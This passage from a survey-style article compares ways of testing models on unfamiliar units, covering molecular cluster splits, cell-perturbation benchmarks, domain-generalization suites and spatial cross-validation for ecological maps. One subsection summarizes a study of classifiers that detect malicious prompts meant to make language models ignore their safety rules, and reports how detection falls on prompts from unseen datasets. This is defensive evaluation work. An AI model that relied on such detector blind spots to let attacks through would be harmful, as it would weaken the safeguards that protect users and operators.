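3. They grouped neighbouring molecules on the map into clusters.
4. They held out whole clusters, about 20% of the molecules, chosen to make the test set as different as possible from the training set.

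The cluster split also made it harder to choose a model. A model's accuracy on ordinary test molecules had a correlation of about 0.9 with its accuracy on molecules held out by scaffold, but only about 0.4 with its accuracy on molecules held out by cluster. The model that scored best on a random split was therefore a much less reliable choice for unfamiliar molecules.

Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester (2025), in *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening*, found the same order of difficulty using 33,118 molecules that the US National Cancer Institute had tested on 60 cancer cell lines. UMAP clusters were hardest, followed by clusters from another method called Butina, then scaffolds, and random folds were only slightly easier than scaffolds. They explain that scaffolds separate molecules poorly because two scaffolds count as unrelated even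 if they differ by a single atom or one is part of the other.

Whether a held-out cluster is truly far from the training data depends on the measure of distance. Chemists usually compare fingerprints with the Tanimoto similarity:

$$T = \frac{c}{a + b - c}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of substructures in the two molecules and $c$ is the number they share. If two molecules have 40 and 50 substructures and share 30, their similarity is 30/60 = 0.5. In Lo-Hi, one of the splits that Fooladi and colleagues tried, no test molecule has a similarity above 0.4 to any training molecule. This requires discarding some molecules, because linking every pair with a similarity above 0.4 typically joins about 95% of a dataset into one network.

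UMAP clusters don't guarantee this, since reducing 2,048 entries to two coordinates can separate similar molecules. *Machine Learning for Electrode Materials* (2026), a study of battery materials, has a similar limitation. It compares holding out one cluster at a time with using folds that contain some of every cluster. Materials in the same cluster were generally closer together than materials in different clusters, and the researchers suspect that distance from other clusters explains the higher errors on the most isolated ones. But they also measured these distances on a two-dimensional map, made with t-SNE, which can distort the distances between clusters.

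Chemists also disagree about how much test molecules should differ from training molecules. Guo and colleagues consider UMAP clusters realistic because modern screening libraries contain many molecules unlike those in typical training data. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) cites earlier work by Robert Sheridan, who found that very dissimilar test sets underestimated how well models performed in practice. Training on older molecules and testing on newer ones gave the most realistic estimates, but most public datasets lack the dates needed for that test. Clusters of very unequal size can also make scores unstable, according to the survey.

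Unequal clusters cause more trouble in small datasets. *Stoichiometric cluster learning for few-shot property prediction of multi-ionic integrated energetic materials* (2026) covers 25 energetic materials, the class that includes explosives. Holding out the perchlorates, the largest family, leaves eight materials for training and 17 for testing, while holding out the nitrates leaves 21 for training. A poor score on the perchlorates could mean that they differ from the other families or that eight materials are too few to learn from.

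### New cell lines and new genes

Biologists want to predict how a cell's gene activity changes after a *perturbation*, such as adding a drug or switching off a gene. Each row of the data is one measured cell. A model may have to generalize to a new perturbation or a new cell type, so a test can hold out whole perturbations or whole cell types.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both in *VCBench*. They compared nine models, three of them simple baselines. For new cell backgrounds, they used 170 cancer cell lines treated with three drugs, and immune cells from eight donors. Even their easier test was unit-level, holding out whole cell lines or donors chosen at random. For the stricter test, they used a pretrained network to turn each line's untreated cells into a list of numbers, and held out lines whose numbers were far from those of any training line. Training and test set sizes were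 the same in both tests.

The models' lists of the 50 most affected genes overlapped with the true lists 21% less for distant cell lines than for random ones, while the correlation between predicted and observed changes fell by only 3%. With distant donors, the overlap fell by 10% and the correlation hardly changed, so reporting only the correlation would have hidden most of the gap in both cases. All nine models had correlations above 0.9 on those donors, but their gene lists overlapped with the true ones by only about 0.35.

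The test for unseen genes gave a similar result. When the researchers held out genes whose proteins were unlike those in training, the overlap was 23% lower and the correlation 7% lower than when they held out randomly chosen genes. But the mean squared error was also about 10% lower, so the models did better on the harder test by that measure.

Piao, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* how a model can have a low error and still miss the important genes. A perturbation often strongly affects only 1% to 10% of the measured genes. The other genes account for most of the squared error, so a model can score well by predicting something close to the average change for every perturbation.

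This also helps explain why simple baselines do so well. One of the baselines in *VCBench*, Linear Additive, predicts

$$\hat{y}_{c,p} = x_c + s_p$$

where $x_c$ is the gene activity of untreated cells of type $c$ and $s_p$ is a learned shift for perturbation $p$, the same in every cell type. It ranked third of the nine models on cell lines and donors combined, and had the best average rank for held-out donors alone. A different baseline ranked best for unseen drugs. The researchers behind *Systema* likewise found that the average response to all training perturbations did about as well as three published models at predicting the effects of unseen gene changes.

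Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, ran a larger benchmark of 13 methods and several baselines on 25 datasets. For unseen genes, predicted gene activity correlated above 0.95 with the measurements in most datasets, largely because perturbed cells remain similar to untreated ones. PerturbNet was clearly better than the other methods at finding the affected genes. No method transferred consistently to unseen cell types, where all of them were poor at identifying the affected genes.

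Models usually transferred better between similar cell types, but similarity did not reliably predict how well they would do. They predicted an immune response across species quite well because the response is much the same in each. They did badly on another dataset, where the cell types were similar but the drug effects varied. A cell line can therefore be far from the training lines in its untreated state and still be easy to predict.

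These results don't show whether unseen genes or unseen cell types are harder, because Li, You and colleagues used different datasets and mostly different methods for the two tasks. Using separate methods is common in the field. Of the 23 methods listed on BM2-Lab's *scPerturBench reproducibility* page, which accompanies another large benchmark, only one handles both tasks. The tasks also differ in how many genes or cell types are available. *Differentiable Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Predicting Cellular Responses to Gene Perturbation* (2026) trains on 669 gene perturbations in its test of unseen genes, but has only four cell types in total.

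### Shared rows, missing relatives or too few units?

Shared rows are the main cause of the gap in the ECG study. The study cannot separate the effect of a source's fingerprint from those of different patients and labelling habits, because all three change at a new hospital.

A random split of molecules shares rows in the same way. Accuracy drops further from scaffold to cluster splits mainly because the training data lack similar units. Guo and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence because they combined the predictions from all seven folds, so every split was scored on the same molecules. Fooladi and colleagues scored different molecules under each split, and some of their clusters may be harder to predict regardless of the training data. For the 25 energetic materials, the effect of missing relatives can't be separated from the effect of having too few units.

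Mao and colleagues compared two unit-level tests of equal size, so a lack of similar units in the training data is the most likely cause of their gap as well. But the two tests used different cell lines, and the distant lines may have responded less to the drugs. Weak responses give low squared errors and make the affected genes hard to find, which is the pattern the researchers saw.

*A leakage-aware benchmark for evaluating chemical and cellular generalization* tests how much of the gap comes from having fewer training records. On a drug-response dataset called OpenProblems, a linear model using the cell type and the drug's structure scored 0.362 on a random split and 0.118 on a strict split, where both the drug's scaffold and the cell type were new. Always predicting the average response scored 0.234 and 0.172, so the linear model did better than the average on the random split but worse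 on the strict one. The strict split also had about a quarter fewer training records. Reducing the random split to the same number of training records narrowed the gap between the linear model's two scores only from 0.244 to 0.218, so the smaller number of records explains about a tenth of it.

Training sets with the same number of records can still contain different numbers of units. The benchmark's other dataset, Sci-Plex 3, covers three cell lines. A model trains on two of them in the strict test and on all three in the matched random test. The remaining gap in that dataset could come from the missing line being different or from two lines being too few.

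None of these studies drew a learning curve over units like the one Funato and Sawada drew for Japanese rivers. Leinonen and colleagues trained models on one, three or four sources, but did not plot accuracy against the number of sources. When Mao and colleagues increased the share of cells they used from 25% to 100%, the correlation rose from 0.122 to 0.154 with one method of aligning the datasets, but changed little with another method or when they pooled the datasets without aligning them. They also added whole datasets one at a time. One addition improved all six of their measures on average and another worsened all six, although every dataset came from the same cell line. Their collection of 170 cancer cell lines would be large enough for a learning curve over cell lines, from five training lines to more than 100.

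## How does machine learning test models on unseen domains?

Machine-learning researchers call prediction for unfamiliar units *domain generalization*. A model learns from several domains and then has to work on a new one. A domain is data with a common origin, such as the photos from one wildlife camera or the tissue slides from one hospital, so it can be a single unit or a whole group. The standard test is leave-one-domain-out, a form of group holdout that holds out each domain in turn and averages the scores.

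### DomainBed and WILDS

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of training methods for domain generalization but had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of these methods with standard training under identical conditions. Standard training pools examples from all training domains and minimizes the total error. The special methods add to this, for example by penalizing differences between domains in the network's internal features.

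"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight methods with standard training on DomainBed, a testbed of seven image collections. One of them, PACS, has four domains: photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and test domain and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Averaged over the seven collections, none of the eight methods beat standard training by more than one percentage point. Standard training also beat the best published results, probably because the researchers used a larger network, tuned it carefully and randomly cropped and recolored the training images.

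Accuracy varied widely between test domains. On PACS, models trained the standard way classified 97.8% of photos correctly but only 78.0% of cartoons. The original protocol reports only the average, so *DGSAM* (2025), which introduces a newer training method, also reports the standard deviation across test domains.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that all their collections were realistic. They noted that someone who wanted to classify cartoons could collect and label a few. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets in which the change of domain comes from a real application. It uses one fixed split for each dataset instead of rotating the test domain. The next table shows results for standard training on five of them. Each dataset has its own measure of accuracy, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

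| Task | Domains | Familiar domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumors in tissue slides | 5 hospitals | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Naming animals in photos | 323 cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding wheat heads in photos | 47 combinations of place and time | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Predicting the activity of molecules | 120,084 scaffolds | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| Completing computer code | 8,421 code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 |

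The size of such a gap depends on how the researcher measures accuracy on familiar domains. The wheat detector trains on photos of European fields and is tested on photos from North America. Farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to tell apart. Comparing North American scores with scores on other European photos would mix the effect of unfamiliar fields with the effect of harder photos. Koh and colleagues avoided this by training a second model on photos from both regions and testing it on the North American ones. For the tissue slides, they used the simpler comparison, so some of the 23-point drop may come from harder slides at the test hospital.

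Koh and colleagues chose datasets for WILDS that had large drops in accuracy on new domains, so WILDS does not show how often a new domain reduces accuracy. They also list real changes of domain that caused no appreciable drop, including driving scenes from new locations and product reviews from new categories.

On most of the ten datasets, three special methods did no better than standard training. On the tissue slides, they scored between 59.5 and 68.4, compared with 70.3 for standard training. The clear exception was a dataset of online comments, where the task was to do well on minority groups that were in the training data.

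Standard training has remained hard to beat. *REVELIO* (Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues, 2025, since revised) cites a 2026 benchmark of models that combine several kinds of input, in which specialized methods did only marginally better than standard training. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2025) reports a larger gain. Its method averaged 72.6% accuracy on four DomainBed datasets, against 68.9% for DomainBed's standard training. The protocol has hardly changed, and *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still holds out one DomainBed domain at a time.

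### Choosing a model without the target domain

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared three ways of choosing hyperparameters:

- *Training-domain validation* keeps back 20% of each training domain and picks the model that is most accurate on those images. It assumes that the target domain resembles the training domains.
- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* holds out each training domain in turn, picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the held-out domains, and retrains on all the training domains. It assumes that the training and target domains are draws from one larger population of domains.
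- *Test-domain validation*, or the "oracle", picks the model that is most accurate on labeled images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed only 20 looks at these images, one per hyperparameter setting, and do not consider the result a valid benchmark score.

All three cases use the same final test, on a domain the model never trained on. The table gives the accuracy of standard training under each rule, in percent. The last column is the average without Colored MNIST.

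| Rule for choosing the model | All seven collections | Colored MNIST | Other six collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 52.0 | 69.5 |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.8 | 34.2 | 68.7 |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9 | 58.5 | 70.7 |

The choice of rule changed the average by up to five points, more than the difference between any two training methods under the same rule. Most of this change comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial set of handwritten digits in which color predicts the label differently in each domain. It has only three domains. After the researcher sets aside one for testing and one for validation, only one is left for training, and a model can't learn from a single domain that color is unreliable.

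The validation rule can also change which method scores higher. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features for which the same classifier works best in every domain. With training-domain validation, it averaged 66.0% accuracy, one point behind standard training. With test-domain validation, it averaged 69.2%, slightly ahead of standard training, because it reached 70.2% on Colored MNIST. A researcher who tuned IRM on the test domain and the baseline on the training domains would report an advantage of more than two points, nearly all of it due to the tuning.

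These results are mildly reassuring for an analyst who has to tune a model on data-rich units. On the six other collections, training-domain validation did slightly better than holding out whole domains. But those collections have at most six domains each, so the held-out estimates are based on very few domains, and the models behind them had one fewer to learn from. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) also recommends training-domain validation as a fair basis for comparison, though it may not be the best guide to accuracy elsewhere. Koh and colleagues instead used validation domains that differed from both the training and the test domains. This is closer to the real task, but it requires more domains, and a data-scarce project has few to spare.

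### Three training domains or one

Leave-one-domain-out testing trains a model on every domain except one and tests it on the one left out. The score therefore reflects the accuracy lost because the training data is less similar to the test data, but very little of the accuracy lost from having less training data. Estimating accuracy when labeled data comes from only one hospital or one camera requires a different test, which trains the model on one domain and tests it on each of the others.

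Cho and colleagues used both tests to compare their optimizer, GENIE, with several others, including Adam, the usual choice in this field. An optimizer is the rule that updates a network's weights during training. Each of the four collections has four domains, so in the leave-one-domain-out test each model trains on three. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Collection | GENIE, three training domains | GENIE, one training domain | Adam, three training domains | Adam, one training domain |
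|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photos and drawings) | 87.8 | 69.5 | 84.2 | 64.3 |
| VLCS (photos from four sources) | 80.7 | 69.9 | 77.3 | 56.2 |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 69.7 | 58.6 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 52.0 | 36.0 | 44.4 | 33.5 |
| Average | 72.6 | 58.5 | 68.4 | 51.2 |

GENIE's average error rate rose from 27% to 42% when it was trained on one domain instead of three. Both averages cover the same test domains, so harder tests do not explain the difference. The three-domain result came from leave-one-domain-out testing, which already tests on an unseen domain, but it overstated GENIE's accuracy with a single training domain by 14 points.

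The differences between optimizers also grew, with average accuracy ranging from 67.9% for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to 72.6% for GENIE with three training domains, and from 44.7% to 58.5% with one. The GENIE columns are the most reliable, because Cho and colleagues took the other optimizers' three-domain scores from an earlier paper. In that paper, SGD scored 68.5% on OfficeHome, but in their own run it scored 51.3% with the standard amount of training. SGD scored 45.9% with one domain, so it lost either 23 points or 5, depending on which run is the baseline.

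A single domain also has fewer images than three domains, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the number of domains from the effect of the amount of data. Oppelt and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two. Their classifier uses heart signals, eye tracking and other measurements to tell whether a person is doing an easy or a demanding task. They recorded 83 people in four applications: a memory test called the n-back, a driving simulator, and the video games *Overcooked! 2* and *Hogwarts Legacy*. They first compared training on the target application with training only on the others. In both cases, they tested the classifier on people it had not trained on. The scores are AUCs, where guessing would score 0.5.

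| Target application | Trained on the target application | Trained on all the others |
|---|---|---|
| Memory test | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Driving simulator | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| *Overcooked! 2* | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| *Hogwarts Legacy* | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The classifier did worse than guessing on driving. Part of the reason is that the driving and gaming studies had mostly different participants and took place at different times with different setups. Oppelt and colleagues estimated the effect of these differences from the memory test, which people in both studies took, and found that they explained only about a fifth of the loss for driving but most of the loss for the games.

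They then cut the training data from several applications to the size of the data from one, so that only the variety differed. Training on several applications instead of driving alone, which is a poor source for the others, raised the AUC by 0.25 to 0.51. When driving was the target, more variety lowered the AUC by 0.10 to 0.17. In most other cases the effect was small, and adding more data from the same mix of applications made no consistent difference. Training on several applications significantly beat training on the best single one in only one of eight comparisons. But researchers usually can't tell in advance which single source is best, so training on several still reduces the risk of relying on a bad one.

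Cho and colleagues' results suggest that the number of training domains matters a lot, but Oppelt and colleagues' results suggest that it often doesn't. The studies differ in many ways; for example, Cho and colleagues did not keep the amount of data fixed. Oppelt and colleagues used only four applications, so they can't say what effect ten or twenty would have. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances* includes a similar design for images, which adds training domains while keeping the total amount of training the same.

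The names of these tests don't reliably indicate how much training data they allow, so readers need to check how many domains each model trained on. *Let Synthetic Data Shine* (2025) describes its protocol as leave-one-domain-out, but it trains on one domain and tests on the other three. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026), a study of planning problems written as text, rates leave-one-out as harder than training on a single domain, even though its leave-one-out test trains on eight domains. In Cho and colleagues' work with images, training on a single domain was harder.

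### Malicious prompts from an unseen dataset

The choice of test also matters for the classifiers that companies use to flag malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a language model ignore its safety rules. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested such a classifier on about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public datasets. The classifier is a logistic regression on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. Fomin merged two closely related datasets and held out each of the resulting 17 in turn.

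The reported AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen benign one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. The AUC was 0.996 when prompts were shuffled into five folds, meaning the classifier ranked about one pair in 250 wrongly. When whole datasets were held out, the AUC was 0.912, and it ranked about one pair in 11 wrongly.

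Holding out a whole dataset gives a much lower score than five-fold cross-validation, and the amount of training data can't explain the difference. Five-fold cross-validation trains on 80% of the prompts, about 84,000. Holding out any one dataset leaves at least 90,000 for training, since the largest has 15,000.

Fomin repeated the comparison with activations from three other language models.

| Language model | Five-fold AUC | AUC with whole datasets held out |
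|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |

The five-fold scores are almost identical, and Llama's is the lowest. When whole datasets are held out, Llama ranks second, far ahead of both Qwen models. Anyone choosing between Llama and a Qwen model by five-fold score would have picked the worse one for prompts from a new source. Results also differed greatly between datasets. On one held-out dataset of attacks on AI agents, the classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks using Llama's activations and none using the smaller Qwen model's.

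Prompts from the same dataset share a format and a style, much like the ECG recordings from one hospital. A second classifier identified the source dataset from Llama's activations 89% of the time. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so a classifier that recognizes one of these datasets can predict the label from that alone. The gap was also 12.5 points in accuracy on five datasets that contain both kinds, so this doesn't fully explain it. Fomin tried seven standard domain-generalization methods, but none came close to closing the gap. They changed held-out accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

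The AUC of 0.912 pools the scores of 17 classifiers, each trained with a different dataset left out. If some classifiers tend to give higher scores than others, pooling lowers the AUC even when each ranks its own prompts well. Accuracy at a fixed threshold needs no pooling, but it also suffers if a classifier's scores all shift up or down. This accuracy fell by 1 to 25 points on all six datasets that have official test sets. Fomin also warns that even the stricter test would be too easy if the datasets were built in similar ways, and could be too easy or too hard if they were unrepresentative.

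### New configurations or new tasks for a microscope agent

Some data have two kinds of unit, and the analyst has to decide which kind to hold out. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (Johnson and Abshire, 2026) reports tests of AI agents that operate X-ray microscopes. These agents are language models that can call software tools, for example to move the sample or take an image. The paper covers 1,949 runs of 105 agent configurations on 53 tests. The configurations differed in the language model, the number of cooperating agents, the documents the agents could consult and other settings.

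Johnson and Abshire then trained a second, statistical model to predict whether a given configuration would pass a given test. If such predictions worked for new tasks, an engineer could choose a configuration without trying them all. Each run belongs to one configuration and one test, so they cross-validated in two ways, with up to five folds. The table gives the AUC.

| Held out of training | Random forest | Logistic regression |
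|---|---|---|
| Whole configurations | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Whole tests | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The random forest looked useful when configurations were held out but was barely better than guessing when tests were held out, because it had mostly learned how hard each test is. Almost every working configuration passed the simple tests, such as moving one part of the instrument, and most failed several long workflows. Test identity was the strongest predictor, ahead of the choice of language model. Knowing how hard a test is helps predict how a new configuration will do on it, but doesn't help with a new test.

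The two rows differ in their inputs as well as in what was held out. For the second row, Johnson and Abshire removed the test's identity from the inputs, since it gives no information about a test the model has never trained on. They did not report the first comparison without that input, so it is unclear how much of the 0.78 came from the configurations themselves. They also checked whether the many easy tests were hiding a useful signal, but removing those tests made no material difference.

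The model also had no description of a new test, such as how many steps it takes or whether it involves image analysis. This is like predicting river flow in an ungauged basin without data on the basin's weather or terrain. Johnson and Abshire suggest adding such descriptions, but have not tested this. Their low score therefore shows that settings alone were not enough with 53 very different tests, but it doesn't rule out predicting results on new tasks.

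Johnson and Abshire used the model's predictions to pick candidate configurations, then compared them directly. The best used a single agent with a heavily reduced set of documents, but a simple agent with no documents did about as well on the 53 tests.

### What pretraining changes

Researchers almost always start with a large model already trained on a huge general dataset, usually gathered from the web, and then train it further on their own domains. Even if they hold out a domain during this further training, the original dataset may contain many similar examples, which would make the test domain less unseen than it looks.

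In DomainBed's results on PACS, the standard model was far more accurate on held-out photos than on any other held-out domain. This may be because such networks are usually pretrained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photos.

The problem has grown with the scale of pretraining. Many recent methods start from CLIP, a type of model that learns from hundreds of millions of web images and their captions. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured how much such methods depend on what the model already knew:

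1. Before any further training, they used the pretrained model to turn each test image and its correct label into two lists of numbers, and calculated how similar the lists were.
2. They dropped images with very low similarity, many of which had wrong labels, and images with very high similarity, which often contained the label as written text.
3. They divided the rest into well-matched and poorly matched images, with the threshold where accuracy began to improve markedly.
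4. They trained models on DomainBed's training domains as usual and scored the two sets of test images separately.

The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five DomainBed collections. CLIPood was the best single method overall. The model in the last row also trained on labeled images from the test domain.

| Model | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no further training | 79.0 | 48.1 |
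| Standard training | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Trained on the test domain as well | 91.0 | 75.8 |

The pretrained model outperformed standard training without learning anything from the training domains. Much of a leave-one-domain-out score can therefore come from pretraining, and standard training on the available domains can undo some of what the model learned in pretraining.

CLIPood scored 28 points lower on the poorly matched images. Some of that drop is unrelated to unseen domains, because these images are harder for every model. They often show the labeled object as a small part of a larger scene, and even the model that trained on the test domain lost 15 points on them. The gap between CLIPood and that model is a fairer measure, and it was 6 points on the well-matched images and 19 on the poorly matched ones. The wildlife photos of TerraIncognita account for most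 of both gaps. Without them, the gaps are about 0.4 and 8 points, so CLIPood still trails by more on the poorly matched images, but the difference is smaller.

A good match between a test image and its label does not prove that the pretraining data contained that image or similar ones. Teterwak and colleagues also searched the pretraining data for the image most similar to each test image. The similarity between the two images predicted accuracy only weakly, while the match between image and label predicted it well. Accuracy seems to depend on how well the model learned a kind of image, and having similar images in the pretraining data doesn't guarantee that.

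The same problem could affect Fomin's test. His datasets are public, and the language models may have processed some of them in pretraining. If so, even the AUC of 0.912 would be too high for a truly new kind of attack. Tests on held-out languages could also be affected. A model pretrained on a lot of Portuguese text should predict held-out Portuguese labels much more accurately than labels in a language that rarely appears on the web, so averaging the two scores would overstate its accuracy on the rarer language.

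## When is ordinary k-fold the right test, and when are strict holdouts too harsh?

A stricter test usually gives a lower score, but not always a more accurate one. If people will use a model only on units much like those it trained on, a test that removes all similar units from training makes the model look worse than it is. Ecologists have argued about this since 2020 for maps that predict forest biomass, soil carbon and similar quantities from satellite and climate data. In these maps a unit is one place, often a square of land about 1 km across, with a single measured value. Ordinary k-fold splits the places at random, and a group is a cluster or block of neighboring places.

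### A forest map with two very different scores

Two widely used maps of tropical forest biomass (the weight of the trees on each hectare) show opposite regional patterns in central Africa, although both had good validation scores. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, traced the contradiction to how researchers test such maps. They used forest inventories of 11.8 million trees in five countries to get biomass values for about 60,000 squares. They trained a random forest on 36 satellite, climate and terrain variables and tested it with ten random folds. Then they divided the squares into 44 geographic clusters, each up to about 150 km across, and held out one cluster at a time.

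| Test | R² | Typical error, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 clusters, one held out at a time | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Always predicting the training average | – | 82 |

Compared with always predicting the average, the model reduced the error by 31% in the random test and by 5% in the cluster test.

The researchers also varied the distance between the test and training data. For each of 1,000 test squares, they removed all training squares within a given radius and retrained the model. R² was 0.50 when they removed none, about 0.15 at 50 km and almost zero beyond 100 km. A model that used only the coordinates of each square did about as well at every distance. The satellite and climate variables evidently helped mainly by indicating where a square was, to within about 25 km. Forest biomass in the region is correlated over distances of up to about 120 km,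 so location allows a fair guess only near a measured square.

Ploton and colleagues' evidence shows that the model can fill small gaps between measured squares but can't predict biomass 100 km away from them. This is a narrower claim than their conclusion that random validation is "inherently invalid in a geospatial context". The accuracy of the whole map depends on how much of it lies near a measured square, which neither k-fold score reflects.

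### When new units neighbor the known ones

The best argument for ordinary k-fold is that random folds can reproduce the conditions of use. If the analyst's units are a random draw from the target setting, a held-out unit will be about as close and as similar to the training units as a new unit would be. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) based their reply to Ploton and colleagues, *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, on the theory of random sampling, in which correlation between neighboring places does not bias the accuracy estimate.

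Suppose, for example, that a map has 1,000 squares. The 900 squares near a training plot have an average squared error of 10, and the 100 far from any plot have an average of 40, so the whole map averages 13. A random sample of squares contains, on average, nine near squares for every far one, so its expected squared error is also 13, however similar neighboring squares are. A test restricted to far squares would give 40.

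In a *probability sample*, every place in the target area has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Wadoux and colleagues think map makers should collect a new probability sample after making the map and compare its measurements with the map's predictions. This tests the released map itself, without folds, and gives valid confidence intervals.

To compare the methods, they treated an existing biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 km area in the Amazon basin as the truth, so they could calculate any model's real error. They drew 500 training squares at random, on a regular grid or in clusters, and repeated each kind of draw 500 times. A new probability sample gave an unbiased estimate of the error for all three kinds of draw. Random folds gave a nearly unbiased estimate for the random and regular draws. The spatial tests, copied from Ploton and colleagues' methods, overstated the error for all three.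 The test that removed all training squares within 350 km of the test square overstated it most.

Some geometry explains why that test was so harsh. When $n$ points lie at random in an area $A$, the average distance from a place to the nearest point is about

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{A}{n}} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{928 \times 1642}{500}} \approx 28 \text{ km}$$

The map therefore needed predictions about 28 km from the nearest training square, but the test measured accuracy at 350 km or more. For a test square in the middle of the area, excluding the circle around it also removed about a quarter of the training data.

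The same experiment shows a weakness in the argument, because random folds gave too low an error when the training squares were clustered, as they usually do with clustered data. Wadoux and colleagues thought random folds still did less badly than the spatial tests in that case. According to Linnenbrink and colleagues, several later studies have cited Wadoux and colleagues' paper to justify random folds. Others follow Ploton and colleagues and use spatial tests. For example, *Comparing statistical learning models in wastewater-based epidemiology* (2026) divided 152 sewage treatment works into ten spatial blocks to compare models of norovirus levels. That suits predictions for an area without monitored works, but could overstate the error for a site surrounded by monitored ones.

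### Few collections of units are random samples

Which test is right depends on whether the labeled units are a random sample of the target area. Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, checked this for three public datasets behind global maps of soil properties, leaf area and nematodes (small worms that live in soil). For each dataset, they compared the distance from each measured site to the nearest other one with the distance from any place on land to the nearest measured site. In a random sample, the two sets of distances are about the same. In all three datasets they differed, because the sites were concentrated in Europe and North America and, within those continents, around intensively studied places.

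The choice of test greatly changes the scores of such maps. Linnenbrink and colleagues cite a study in which R² for the nematode map was 0.46 with random folds and 0.19 with spatial folds, and R² for the leaf map was 0.62 with random folds and 0.30 with spatial folds. Nobody knows the true values, so we can't tell from these scores which test is right.

Simulations can show that, and the critics of spatial tests later ran one themselves. In *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (2022), De Bruin, Brus and colleagues, including all four researchers behind the 2021 paper, treated maps of biomass and soil carbon in western Europe as the truth. They drew samples of about 5,000 training points in five patterns, 100 times per pattern. One pattern used the layout of Ploton and colleagues' African sites, enlarged and moved to Europe, which left large areas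 without any points.

With random or regular samples, random folds came within 10% of the true error in nearly every draw, while spatial blocks overstated it. With the African layout, random folds made the maps look far too accurate. Spatial blocks came closest to the true error, though they slightly understated it for biomass. So for the kind of sample Ploton and colleagues had, their critics' own experiment supports using spatial blocks.

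Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *kNNDM CV* with only 100 training points on the Iberian Peninsula. Random folds were reliable for random samples but failed for clustered ones. Spatial folds usually overstated the error, and their estimates varied the most from draw to draw. The table combines these three studies with the Amazon simulation by Linnenbrink and colleagues (2026).

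| Where the measured places are | Random folds | Spatial blocks or clusters | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread randomly or regularly over the map | About right | Error too high | Wadoux and colleagues; de Bruin and colleagues; Linnenbrink and colleagues (2024) |
| Clustered, with some in most areas | Error too low | Error usually too high | The same three |
| Clustered, with large areas unmeasured | Error far too low | Closest, but still biased | de Bruin and colleagues |
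| All in a different region from the map | Error too low | Error too low | Linnenbrink and colleagues (2026) |

All of these simulations use existing maps or artificial surfaces as the truth. These are smoother than real landscapes, so the models were probably more accurate than they would be in the field. De Bruin and colleagues see no reason why this would change the direction of the biases.

The same distinction applies to rivers. For an ungauged river in a well-gauged part of Japan or the United States, a test that holds out random basins is a reasonable guide. It would be nearly unbiased if the agency had chosen at random which rivers to gauge. But most gauges are on large, permanent rivers, so even in these regions the score may not hold for small streams that dry up. For a country without gauges, the world's gauged rivers are far from a random sample of the rivers to be predicted.

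Clustered data can also make a model look less accurate than it is. In *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, Brenning and Suesse (2026) mapped nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, across Germany using 503 monitoring stations. Half of the stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Pollution is harder to predict in cities, where the errors of a simple linear model had three times the variance they had in the countryside. When the researchers gave more weight to the stations most like the rest of the country, the estimated error was typically 15–35% lower than with the other tests, including ordinary k-fold.

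A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose the error variance is 3 in the densest 2% of the country and 1 elsewhere. The average variance is 2 over the stations and 1.04 over the whole country, so the typical error (the square root of that average) is about 28% lower for the country than for the stations. However, the researchers could not check their estimate against the truth, and after weighting, the 503 stations carried only as much information as about 63 equally weighted ones.

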